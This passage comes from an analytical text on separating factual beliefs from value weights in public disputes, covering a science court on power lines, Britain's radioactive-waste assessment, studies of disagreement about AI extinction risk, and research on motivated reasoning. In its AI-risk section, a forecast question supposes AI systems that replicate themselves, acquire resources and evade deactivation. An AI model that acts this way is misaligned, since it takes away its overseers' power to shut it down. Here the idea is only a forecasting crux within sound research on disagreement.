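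Mazur passed the criticisms on, and Marino and Becker revised their list. They now claimed that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a specified 765-kilovolt line would differ from similar unexposed people in growth, biological stress, the nervous and cardiovascular systems, and behaviour. They listed indicators for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Researchers could test the claim by comparing the two groups.

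One of the four experts still found the new list almost impossible to judge. He wanted it to state the field strength and exposure time more precisely and to name every indicator in advance, because otherwise Marino and Becker could respond to a negative result by suggesting more. Two others thought the list was specific enough to disagree with, and the fourth did not comment.

The request to fix the indicators was a good one for another reason too. The revised list names 18 of them as examples. If the lines had no effect and researchers tested each indicator at the usual 5% significance level, they would still find at least one "significant" difference about 60% of the time, assuming the indicators vary independently. They are not fully independent, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. Without a rule about how many differences count as evidence of an effect, a study of harmless lines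 could easily seem to support the lines' critics.

The exchange also ended one dispute. Marino and Becker had believed that one of the opposing experts thought low-intensity fields could not produce biological effects, and they directed their first claim at him. He told Mazur that he did not hold that view. The two sides had been arguing since 1974 with almost no direct contact, and nobody had made them compare their positions point by point.

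A ministry with two disagreeing panels could make the same check cheaply. Before commissioning research on whether a gene drive can spread, it could ask each panel to write down what it thinks the other believes, and then ask the other panel whether that is right.

#### Why the experts refused to debate

Mazur now had a list of disputed claims, most of which researchers could test. He invited the experts to debate them, but those who considered the lines safe declined as a group. One called the adversarial format "anti-science", and another dismissed Marino's arguments as sophistry. Several thought a public debate would do their side more harm than good. They thought it might give Marino credibility he did not deserve, or contradict bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences and disrupt the country's electricity supply.

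Some of these reasons are legitimate. An expert who is confident that the evidence is on her side, and whom official bodies already agree with, has little to gain from an untried court, and it could go wrong. But the same reasoning applies whenever one side is winning, so a voluntary science court would often lack one of its parties. Mazur concluded that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals and only secondarily about facts.

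He still thought the facts were worth settling, for the sake of people who had not taken a side. He expected previously uninvolved citizens to join the opposition to fluoridated water if a credible court found real grounds to doubt its safety. He expected support to shift towards the utilities if the court found that the health objections to power lines had no scientific basis. The debate never took place, so the exercise could not test either prediction. It does show that hostile experts can produce testable claims through a referee, although the evidence comes from a single dispute and one side wrote all the claims.

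Mazur, Marino and Becker replied to the objection that facts and values are inseparable by arguing that a science court needs only a rough separation. How many cancers a nuclear plant will cause each year is a different question from how many are acceptable in exchange for its electricity. Values that both sides share can stay in the factual statements without causing trouble. In *Recasting Science*, Ozawa (1991) raises a different objection to procedures that try to settle the technical questions first. She argues that they ignore how each side uses scientific argument as a political weapon to defeat options it dislikes.

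### Britain's radioactive waste

The UK government had been looking since the 1970s for a permanent site for its most dangerous radioactive waste, which would fill the Royal Albert Hall about five times. Protests stopped several schemes, and in 1997 the government rejected plans for an underground laboratory near the Sellafield nuclear site after a long public inquiry. In 2003 it set up the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) to start again.

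CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) describes an unusually large attempt to separate facts from value weights. The main choice was between burying the waste deep underground (geological disposal) and keeping it in stores that people would have to guard and rebuild. CoRWM drew up 11 main criteria, divided into 27 sub-criteria, with help from the public and interested organisations.

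Specialists then scored each option on each of the smaller criteria. NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade publication, reported that nearly 200 experts advised on the options and that most options performed about equally on most criteria. CoRWM had invited specialists from industry, regulators and environmental groups, but fewer came from environmental groups than it had hoped, particularly to the workshop on safety. It acknowledged that this may have made the scores look more widely agreed than they were.

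In *Waste management options*, the Royal Society judged the scores broadly reasonable, with a few exceptions. It had misgivings about how CoRWM summarised them and pointed out that many of the options could be combined.

#### Who chose the weights?

CoRWM's own members set its 2006 weights by swing weighting in a public session. They drew on the views of citizens' panels, site communities, 15 schools and several thousand people who had met in groups with a discussion guide. The committee considered its weights largely consistent with many of these views, but the discussion groups, for example, ranked the environment first, while CoRWM's members ranked it sixth.

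That may not be a disagreement about values, because the discussion groups judged how important each criterion was, while the members also considered how much the options differed on it. Someone could consistently hold both views of the environment, but we can't tell from the rankings alone whether the public would have accepted the members' weights.

The first column below shows the members' weights for high-level waste. "Burden" means the cost and effort left to future generations, and "flexibility" means the freedom to change course later.

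| | Members' weights (%) | Weights in the hardest test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety, first 300 years | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Security | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Flexibility | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Worker safety | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Environment | 7.1 | 15.6 |
| Ease of implementation | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Amenity | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Social and economic effects | 0.9 | 0.6 |

#### How far the ranking depended on the weights

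With the members' weights, every form of geological disposal beat every form of storage for high-level waste. Halving the weight on burden did not change this, and neither did using the highest cost estimates for disposal and the lowest for storage. Disposal also stayed ahead in tests that changed individual weights by large amounts. According to CoRWM, storage would overtake disposal only if flexibility received about 35% of the total weight. If the other weights shrank in proportion, flexibility would count almost twice as much as public safety over the first 300 years, instead of about two-thirds as much.

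In the hardest test, CoRWM used the weights in the second column to try to represent the views of environmental groups. It also changed some of the scores. Disposal no longer had any advantage over storage on burden, because a leaking repository could leave later generations with an expensive clean-up. A repository kept open for a long time no longer earned extra points for flexibility, because politics might prevent anyone from taking the waste out. Disposal still came first, but underground stores near the existing sites scored almost as high.

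This test changed weights and scores together, as did the bear project's test with the agricultural representative's numbers. It therefore can't show whether disposal nearly lost because environmental groups care about different things or because they expect repositories to work less well. CoRWM would have needed a swap test to find out.

The choice between phased and ordinary disposal depended on a single score, the one for flexibility. Phased disposal, which leaves the repository open for an extended period, came slightly ahead because some specialists thought it offered much more flexibility. Most CoRWM members doubted that anyone would ever retrieve the waste. With a low flexibility score, phased disposal would fall behind, whatever weight the members gave flexibility. For uranium, by contrast, small changes in the weights on burden and flexibility were enough to put storage first.

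An earlier study, summarised in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, found that nuclear industry employees and the lay public weighted criteria differently, and that the differences could significantly affect the choice of waste option. CoRWM's results for high-level waste do not contradict this, because the effect of different weights depends on the scores, and the specialists had scored disposal much higher than the other options on criteria that the members weighted heavily.

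#### The criterion outside the model

CoRWM compared the options over only 300 years, because it doubted that anyone could maintain stores for longer. It therefore assessed public safety after 300 years separately, outside the weighted scores. But much of the opposition to burying waste comes from fear that it will leak, perhaps thousands of years from now. The finding that disposal won under almost any weights didn't cover that risk.

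The members also judged each option as a whole rather than criterion by criterion, and a large majority favoured disposal for most kinds of waste. This agreed with the computed ranking, but it was not an independent check, because the members had already worked through the weighted model at an earlier meeting. CoRWM noticed that flexibility sometimes seemed to matter much more in these discussions than its weight of 16% implied.

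In April 2006 the whole committee endorsed draft recommendations for geological disposal. The draft also called for secure storage in the meantime and for sites only in communities willing to take part. One member recorded a fundamental concern that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated the long-term safety of disposal. Most of the citizens and organisations consulted supported the package. Environmental groups liked many parts of it but mostly still opposed disposal as the final destination for the waste.

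Morton, Airoldi and Phillips (2009) call the recommendations "remarkably well-received" in *Nuclear risk management on stage*, though they had worked on the analysis. CoRWM's independent evaluator judged the analysis valid despite its limitations. Dietz and Morton (2011) are more critical in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, though Morton co-wrote both papers. They think CoRWM should have handled uncertainty with explicit probabilities, as the Stern Review of climate policy did in the same year.

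That criticism matters for separating facts from values. A specialist who gives a repository a middling score may expect middling performance, or may expect excellent performance with a small chance of disaster. In the second case the score already includes a judgement about how much to fear the disaster, which belongs with the value weights. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992), in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, argued more generally that people who don't treat uncertainty explicitly end up mixing facts with values and having unnecessary disputes.

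### Who resisted, and who changed their minds

In Denver and at CoRWM, a public authority needed an answer and had the power to act on it, so people had a reason to take part even if they disliked the procedure. Mazur could only write letters and send reminders. His experts cooperated when asked to criticise a list in private, but withdrew when he proposed a public contest they might lose.

Comparing types of facility without naming a site also helped CoRWM, because no town knew that the waste would be coming to it. The specialists had trouble scoring effects such as noise and traffic, which depend on the site, and these criteria got little weight. CoRWM expected them to matter more once the search for a site began. National agreement on the best option did not guarantee agreement from the people who would live beside it. The government accepted CoRWM's main recommendations later in 2006,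 but in 2013 Cumbria County Council voted to withdraw from the search for a site in its area.

Resistance comes from more than one political side. In New York the defenders of the power lines refused to debate, while in Britain environmental groups remained opposed after the assessment. Ozawa describes how tobacco companies attacked the evidence that smoking causes cancer and promoted the theory that some people's genes make them likely both to smoke and to develop the disease. Officials found this theory less persuasive than the epidemiological studies and required health warnings on cigarette packets, but the industry was still disputing the science of smoking on aircraft in 1987.

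The tobacco case fits Mazur's expectation that evidence changes the minds of onlookers more than those of the parties. So does the Westway, a Manhattan highway project that Ozawa also describes. Its environmental assessment stated that a stretch of the Hudson River could not support significant aquatic life, but a 13-month study then found 22 species of fish there. Ozawa attributes the project's collapse largely to delay, but thinks the scientific studies finally ended it. Opponents had many other reasons to dislike the highway, including doubts that it would improve transport, so their opposition did not depend on the fish findings.

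Both sides accepted the result only in Denver, after the experts' ratings had identified a bullet that gave each side much of what it wanted. In the other disputes, accepting the evidence would have meant giving something up.

Panels of recruited citizens probably resemble Mazur's onlookers more than his experts. Their members have no employer to defend and haven't spent three years testifying for one side, so new evidence about a gene drive may change their recommendations even if it would not change those of the drive's developers or committed opponents.

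## Where the disagreement lies in disputes about AI risk

Two studies of arguments about AI risk found that the two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen. One study brought opponents together for two months, and the other used language models to analyse podcast interviews. The dispute can sound like one about priorities because some critics of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity call it a distraction from nearer harms, such as lost jobs and misinformation.

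### Two months of arguing about extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, which ran in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction below 1%. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and expected them to give forecasts above 10%. The two groups took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in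 advance on what evidence would change their minds.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three attributed this to the policy response to AI rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

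Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle, because each side could summarise most of the other's case. But the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out at least one claim, that survival requires many things to go right, which came first in the concerned group's own list. A reader commenting on the institute's summary of the project noticed the omission.

### How to score a crux

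Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions that would be answerable by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these and longer ones on four. Rosenberg and colleagues then scored each question in two ways.

Value of information measures how much one person can expect to learn from the answer to a question. In one example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. If they do, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 15.7%.

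The score depends on a standard measure of uncertainty, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. The value of the question is Alice's present uncertainty minus the uncertainty she expects to have once she knows the answer:

H(0.20) − [0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157)] = 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045

(The logarithms are to base 10.) So the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, which is typical of the better questions in the study. For each participant's own best question, the median reduction was 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

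Value of discrimination measures how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. The strongest crux by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The published example is a pair with the aliases Blake and Yael:

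| | Chance of a yes | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues weighted the two possible gaps using a 22% chance of a yes, which they derived from the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds. The weighted gap is then about 21.7 points. They report 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then apply the percentage to the gap. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

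Even this small reduction needs careful reading. If the weighting used Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap would still be 22.7 points, because nobody can coherently expect to change her mind in a particular direction. The gap shrinks only because the calculation treats a yes as less likely than she does. And if METR did find these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before, since Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly move. (The median sceptic would move further than Blake, from 0.1% to 1%, but thought a yes had only a 1% chance.)

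A low forecast also limits how likely the answer to any question is to raise it substantially. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

### Disagreeing about what the evidence would mean

For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would become much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, halved their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would ignore this change. For the median pair, learning the answer would be expected to widen the disagreement by about 10%.

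Participants also disagreed about what rapid economic growth would show. Ten of the 22 thought that a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15% would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming, so they would draw opposite conclusions from the same growth figures.

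Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. Their median probabilities for a severe outcome from AI within a thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, were also fairly close, at 40% and 30%. But the concerned group put 35% on such an outcome before 2100, while the sceptics put 7.6%. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

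Some of the disagreement was about what evidence to rely on, which is neither a belief about AI nor a value weight. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour first. Another reader of the institute's summary suggested that this may not reflect a general difference in outlook, because anyone who predicts an unprecedented event has to rely on theory. A fair test would compare the two groups on other subjects, where the sceptics were the ones predicting something unprecedented.

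Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030. The groups made their forecasts in 2023, in the weeks after GPT-4 became available, and the same people may believe something different now.

### What models found in podcast interviews

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied podcast guests rather than recruited participants. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews released between 2018 and 2026. For each conclusion a guest reached, the models listed the supporting premises and sorted them into five kinds.

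The models DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic. If the two conclusions could not both be true, the models looked for a divergence, a point on which the two arguments make incompatible claims. A root divergence is one that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

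The models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk and judged that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. The examples below paraphrase premises from the interviews, and the percentages are averages across pairs with at least one divergence:

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of root divergences | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages, like a spam filter | 40.1% | 28.6% |
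| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | Contact with real people is better than contact with machines | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | Permanent control of a superintelligence would be a "perpetual safety machine" | about 4% | about 5.5% |

The last column matters because guests who rarely mention values will rarely contradict each other about them. Causal and forecast premises made up a larger share of the disagreement than of the conversation, while factual and evaluative premises made up a smaller share. In the debate about jobs, forecasts made up 47.8% of the roots of disagreement and evaluative premises 6.7%.

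One comparison is between the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. The models found seven differences between their views and traced them to three underlying disagreements: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies is relevant when a mistake allows no second chance.

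#### Where values did appear

In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, every divergence the models found between Eugenia Kuyda and Andrew Huberman was about values. Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Huberman, a neuroscientist, did not dispute her measurements but thought contact with real people was preferable.

Across the companionship debate, evaluative divergences made up 33.4% of all divergences, while evaluative premises made up 25.6% of all premises. This 7.8-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4.8 to +20.6). The sample contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Causal premises were still the largest source of root divergences, at 42.3%. The results support the conclusion that values came up more in this debate than in the other two, but not that values drove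 the disagreement.

#### How reliable are the labels?

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, accepted 196 without reservation, and found no invented content. This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments, but the students worked from summaries written by models and did not check how the models classified the divergences.

The only test of that step is whether the models agreed with each other. On existential risk, both worker models found the same conflict about 74% of the time, and when they did, they labeled it the same type about 85% of the time. Some of the labels are debatable. The models classified the third root of LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement as factual, although the two men could agree on the entire history of technology and still disagree about whether it applies to AI.

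The "evaluative" label also covers more than value weights. In another interview, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the models classified this as evaluative. But this is a standard for judging evidence, and people with the same value weights could disagree about it.

### Could differences in values have gone unnoticed?

Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that speakers often leave their values unstated, and they offer two defences. First, the models inferred the implicit evaluative premises, which made up 42.5% of all evaluative premises in the data, by assuming that each speaker meant their argument to be coherent. Second, the adversarial collaboration, which its organisers also wrote up in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, reached the same conclusion even though its participants had ample opportunity to reveal hidden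 values over months of discussion.

Neither defence is strong. A model will probably fill in a missing value premise with the least controversial one that completes the argument, such as "human extinction is bad". Both sides accept that premise, so it produces no divergence. They may differ on how much economic growth or medical progress they would give up to make extinction slightly less likely.

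The method would mostly miss a difference in value weights even if speakers stated it openly. Two people can both believe that extinction is terrible and that curing diseases is urgent, yet weigh the two very differently without their premises contradicting each other. The models also had instructions not to count differences of emphasis as disagreements, and a difference in value weights is very often a difference of emphasis.

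Counting divergences also treats decisive and minor ones as equally important, unlike the decomposition for the two spraying panels. If two speakers have four causal divergences and one evaluative divergence, the evaluative one may be the only one whose resolution would change either speaker's conclusion.

The main outcome of the adversarial collaboration was a probability, so a concerned participant could care ten times as much about extinction as a sceptic without the difference showing in their forecasts. (Their values might have influenced their beliefs, which is a separate problem.) The organisers had also chosen the two groups because their probabilities differed, so a large gap in beliefs was there from the start.

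Podcast guests also differ from deliberating panels in that they had not studied the same evidence and did not have to choose a policy. Koçak and colleagues compare the investor Ray Dalio in episode 54 with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in episode 367. Their forecasts about jobs may differ partly because of what each guest could have known at the time.

#### A tool with the opposite blind spot

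A method can also make values look like the whole of a disagreement. Stieger, Terberger and colleagues (2026), in *TruthSplit*, present a program that takes an argument, such as a case for a universal basic income, and uses a language model to interpret it from up to three political worldviews. Users choose from six written profiles, including libertarian, communist and religious-conservative ones. The program then sorts the differences into four groups:

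- value conflicts, such as liberty against equality
- different definitions, as when "freedom" means the absence of coercion to one side and the ability to flourish to the other
- assumption gaps, where the sides rely on different assumptions
- priority differences, where the sides share values but rank them differently

The last group is the closest to a difference in value weights, and the podcast study has no equivalent. But TruthSplit holds the argument's factual premises fixed for every worldview, so it can't detect disagreement about those facts. The assumption gaps can be empirical or normative, so that group mixes beliefs and values. A ministry deciding whether to consult geneticists or debate priorities would have to sort that group again by hand.

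Stieger and colleagues tested the program on three philosophy students and 52 other people. The larger group rated how well they understood its account of the disagreements at 4.07 out of 5. The test covered usefulness and clarity, and the developers left the correctness of the explanations for future work. The worldviews also model political positions rather than the beliefs of particular people, so the program can suggest why two panels might disagree but can't establish which reasons apply.

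### When a gap in beliefs matters for policy

At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median forecast of existential risk was still about 167 times the sceptics' median. Differences in values would have to be similarly large to offset this gap, so beliefs probably explain a good deal of what the two groups would recommend.

How much they explain depends on the decision. Suppose a government could slow AI development in a way that both groups expected to halve the risk of catastrophe. The median concerned participant would expect the risk to fall by 10 percentage points, from 20% to 10%. The median sceptic would expect it to fall by 0.06 points, from 0.12% to 0.06%. Each group then has to decide how large a reduction would justify the cost of the slowdown:

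| Smallest reduction that would justify the slowdown | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | Support | Support |
| 1 point | Support | Oppose |
| 20 points | Oppose | Oppose |

If both groups require a reduction of one point, the difference in their beliefs fully explains their disagreement. If both require only 0.05 points, they make the same recommendation despite the 167-fold gap. If the concerned group requires one point and the sceptics require 0.05, both support the slowdown, but their agreement is spurious because the concerned group would oppose the slowdown if it adopted the sceptics' beliefs.

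Forecasts alone can't show which row either group belongs in. One sceptic's comment suggests the top row is not far-fetched. This participant thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. For someone with that view, research that moved the probability from one figure to the other would not change the policy they recommend.

A future adversarial collaboration could find out where the disagreement lies by asking each participant one more question about a specific policy, such as how large a reduction in risk would justify delaying advanced AI by five years. The organisers could then use the answers to run a swap test on the two groups.

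## When beliefs follow values and factual claims carry values

The swap test treats a group's beliefs and its value weights as separate inputs. But a group may expect an option to go badly because it already dislikes that option. Its experts may also make value judgments before they report any facts, when they choose a word such as "harm" or decide how much evidence is enough.

### Beliefs that fit the conclusion too well

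The political scientist Robert Jervis noticed that people who wanted to ban nuclear weapons tests also thought that testing endangered health, did little to improve weapons and raised international tension. Opponents of a ban usually took the opposite view on all three points. Yet the health risks of testing have nothing to do with its military advantages, so one would expect many people to think that tests were both dangerous and useful. Jervis called the pattern belief overkill, meaning that people who lean towards an option adjust their other beliefs until none counts against it.

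Baron looked for the same tendency in an experiment reported in *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* (2009). He showed 171 people 36 pairs of imaginary candidates who differed on one moral issue (such as abortion) and one other issue (such as taxes on high incomes). Participants said which candidate they preferred and which one each issue favoured. Each issue appeared in six pairs, so Baron could measure a person's attitude to it from five pairs and test whether that attitude affected their judgment of the other issue in the sixth.

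On a five-point scale, a one-point difference in attitude to the moral issue moved the judgment of the other issue slightly, by 0.094 points, towards the same candidate. The effect in the other direction was 0.011 points and may have been due to chance. People reversed their usual view of an issue in fewer than 6% of cases, but when they strongly favoured a candidate, 83% of the reversals helped that candidate. Overkill was greater among people who seldom admitted that the two issues pointed to different candidates.

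Baron measured whether people counted a position in a candidate's favour, rather than what they thought would happen. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, studied factual beliefs directly. They asked people about capital punishment, embryonic stem-cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching school students about condoms. For each practice, people first judged how wrong it was regardless of its consequences, and then answered questions about those consequences. On all four subjects, the more wrong people thought a practice was in itself, the more costs and the fewer benefits they expected from it. The link was stronger among people with firmer moral convictions and among those who considered themselves well informed. (The 1,567 participants had chosen to visit a psychologist's website about morality, according to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, so they were not a cross-section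 of the public.)

The same link appeared in the philosophical puzzle about whether to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill several others. People who thought it wrong to push him also thought he was less likely to stop the trolley.

These correlations may arise because people condemn practices they think don't work. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, describe an experiment that Liu and Ditto designed to rule this out. Participants read an essay arguing that capital punishment was either right or wrong in itself, without mentioning deterrence or wrongful convictions. Those who read the essay against it came to see executions as more immoral, and also to think that executions prevented less crime and killed more innocent people. The essay in favour had the opposite effects. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto,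 in *What Is Right Is Right*, call this process "factualization", meaning that people construct justifications for a moral view that only look like descriptions of the world.

Factualization could mislead the ministry's analyst. Suppose the unassisted panel puts a weight of 0.5 on malaria deaths averted and a probability of 0.1 on the gene drive spreading to other insects. The assisted panel puts 0.4 on both. The margins for release over waiting, on the 0–100 scale, are:

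| | Unassisted weights | Assisted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted belief | 11 (release) | 3.2 (release) |
| Assisted belief | −1 (wait) | −11.2 (wait) |

Each panel's recommendation would change if it adopted the other's beliefs, but not if it adopted the other's weights. The ministry would naturally conclude that the panels disagree about a fact, even if their values caused that disagreement. If the assisted panel put the probability of spread at 0.4 only because its members care more about insects, the difference in values produced the whole gap of 22.2 points, although the averaging formula would attribute only 9 points to weights.

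The swap test would still be useful. If geneticists persuaded the assisted panel that the right probability was 0.1, the panel should recommend release, regardless of how it had arrived at 0.4. The ministry therefore needs to know whether the panel would change its recommendation in response to the evidence or find another reason to wait.

### Would you still think so if you were wrong?

One way to test whether an attitude depends on a factual belief is to ask people if they would change the attitude were the belief wrong. Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 people in northern California, of whom 58.8% supported the death penalty and 30.8% opposed it. Respondents generally knew little about the relevant facts and said their attitude would not change if their beliefs about deterrence were wrong. They also tended to endorse every reason on their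 own side. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that the attitude did not come from a set of reasoned beliefs and might be an emotional reflection of how people saw themselves ideologically.

The polling company Gallup got a different answer. In 1991, 76% of Americans said they favoured the death penalty. When Gallup asked these supporters to suppose that new evidence showed the death penalty did not lower the murder rate, support fell to 52%. In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, Radelet and Akers (1996) infer that belief in deterrence is a major reason for public support. The supposition was plausible, since 84% of the 67 current and former presidents of criminology and law associations they surveyed thought the death penalty did not lower the murder rate.

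But about two-thirds of supporters in the Gallup poll would keep their view. Deterrence seems to have been a crux for the other third. A single answer from a panel could hide a division like this, so the ministry should put conditional questions to each member separately. The questions should cover options as well as facts, because support in the 1991 poll fell almost as far, to 53%, if the alternative was life imprisonment without parole.

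People may be poor judges of how they would react to new evidence. They may promise to change their minds and then find a new objection, or say that facts are irrelevant and then be persuaded by them. Miske tested actual reactions by teaching people about errors in how the death penalty works in practice, and found that correcting their misconceptions reduced support for it. This is some evidence against taking people at their word when they say that no fact would change their minds, although the lessons were about errors in carrying out the penalty rather than about deterrence alone.

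An analyst can ask each panel member what she would recommend if the drive could not spread, then compare her answer with the one her own numbers imply. With a weight of 0.4 on deaths, release beats waiting by 8 points in that case. A member with that weight who would still wait may have deceived herself, or the table may leave out something that matters to her. Either way, her recommendation doesn't depend on her belief about spread, so more cage trials would be unlikely to change it.

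### Bias or a different starting point?

People who reason well from different starting beliefs will disagree about which studies to trust, so a panel's dismissal of an inconvenient study does not by itself show motivated reasoning.

Suppose a laboratory reports that the drive does spread to other insects. Both panels think there is a 50% chance that the laboratory is competent. A competent laboratory gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an incompetent one might as well toss a coin. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives these results:

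| | Panel that starts at 0.9 | Panel that starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of spread after the report | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Probability that the laboratory is competent after the report | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The second panel now thinks the laboratory is probably incompetent, mainly because the panel disagrees with the finding. The panel has followed the rule exactly and doubled its estimate of the probability of spread, although its judgment of the laboratory looks like prejudice to an observer.

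The same ambiguity affects research on cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's social group. In an experiment published in 2011 by Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, Americans judged whether a fictional scientist was an expert on a subject such as climate change. His credentials stayed the same, but his position varied. People with an egalitarian, communal outlook were more likely to consider him an expert if he thought the climate risk was high, while people with a hierarchical, individualistic outlook were more likely to do so if he thought it was low. Group loyalty would explain this, but so would the arithmetic in the table, because the two groups probably already held different beliefs about the climate.

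Some newer experiments rule out the second explanation. The economist Michael Thaler asked people for a guess that they considered equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the truth was higher or lower than their guess, and they judged whether the message came from a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies. Because they considered both directions equally likely, they had no reason to trust one message more than the other. They still trusted messages more when the messages suited their politics.

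In January 2020, Barron, Becker and Huck (2021, *Motivated political reasoning*) asked a representative sample of 1,500 Americans about six subjects, including migration and animal welfare, without giving them any new information. Participants rated how likely factual statements were to be true, such as that all countries benefit from the free movement of labour. One group first said how far they agreed with related value statements, such as that people should be free to migrate. Answering a value question provides no evidence about the facts, so it should not affect anyone's factual beliefs.

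Answering the value questions did not change the average belief across all participants, because those on the left and on the right each moved towards the average belief in their own party and these shifts cancelled out. The effect was nearly as large as the difference between left and right among people who had not answered the value questions. Barron and colleagues had registered the analysis by political preference in advance, so they did not find the split by searching through the data afterwards. The shifts might still be due more to party loyalty, which the value questions brought to mind, than to the values themselves.

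A financial motive had no such effect. Participants in another group could see while answering that they would have to decide whether to donate to related charities, but they did not adjust their beliefs to give themselves an excuse for keeping the money.

### Which questions should come first?

One safeguard is to record a panel's weights before it learns the facts. Suppose the assisted panel puts a weight of 0.4 on deaths and favours waiting, then learns from trials that the probability of spread is only 0.05. Release would then lead by 5.6 points. If the panel lowered its weight on deaths to 0.25, waiting would lead by 5.5 points and the panel could keep its recommendation. If the original weight were on record, the change would at least be visible and the panel would have to explain it.

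Barron and colleagues' result complicates this advice, because asking about values first may push factual beliefs apart. The ministry could get its probabilities from experts who never state any weights. If panel members have to supply both probabilities and weights, half of them could answer the value questions first and the other half the factual questions first. A large difference between the halves would show that the order mattered. The analyst would also need to look for shifts in opposite directions, which could cancel out and hide an effect.

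Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, examines another possible safeguard, in which people commit to a prediction, or to an evaluation of new evidence, before they know the results. Each panel could write down the probability it would assign to spread after a clean trial, and after one in which the drive reached a second species. Once the results were known, a panel could still dispute the quality of the trial, but it would already have committed to how a good trial should change its estimate.

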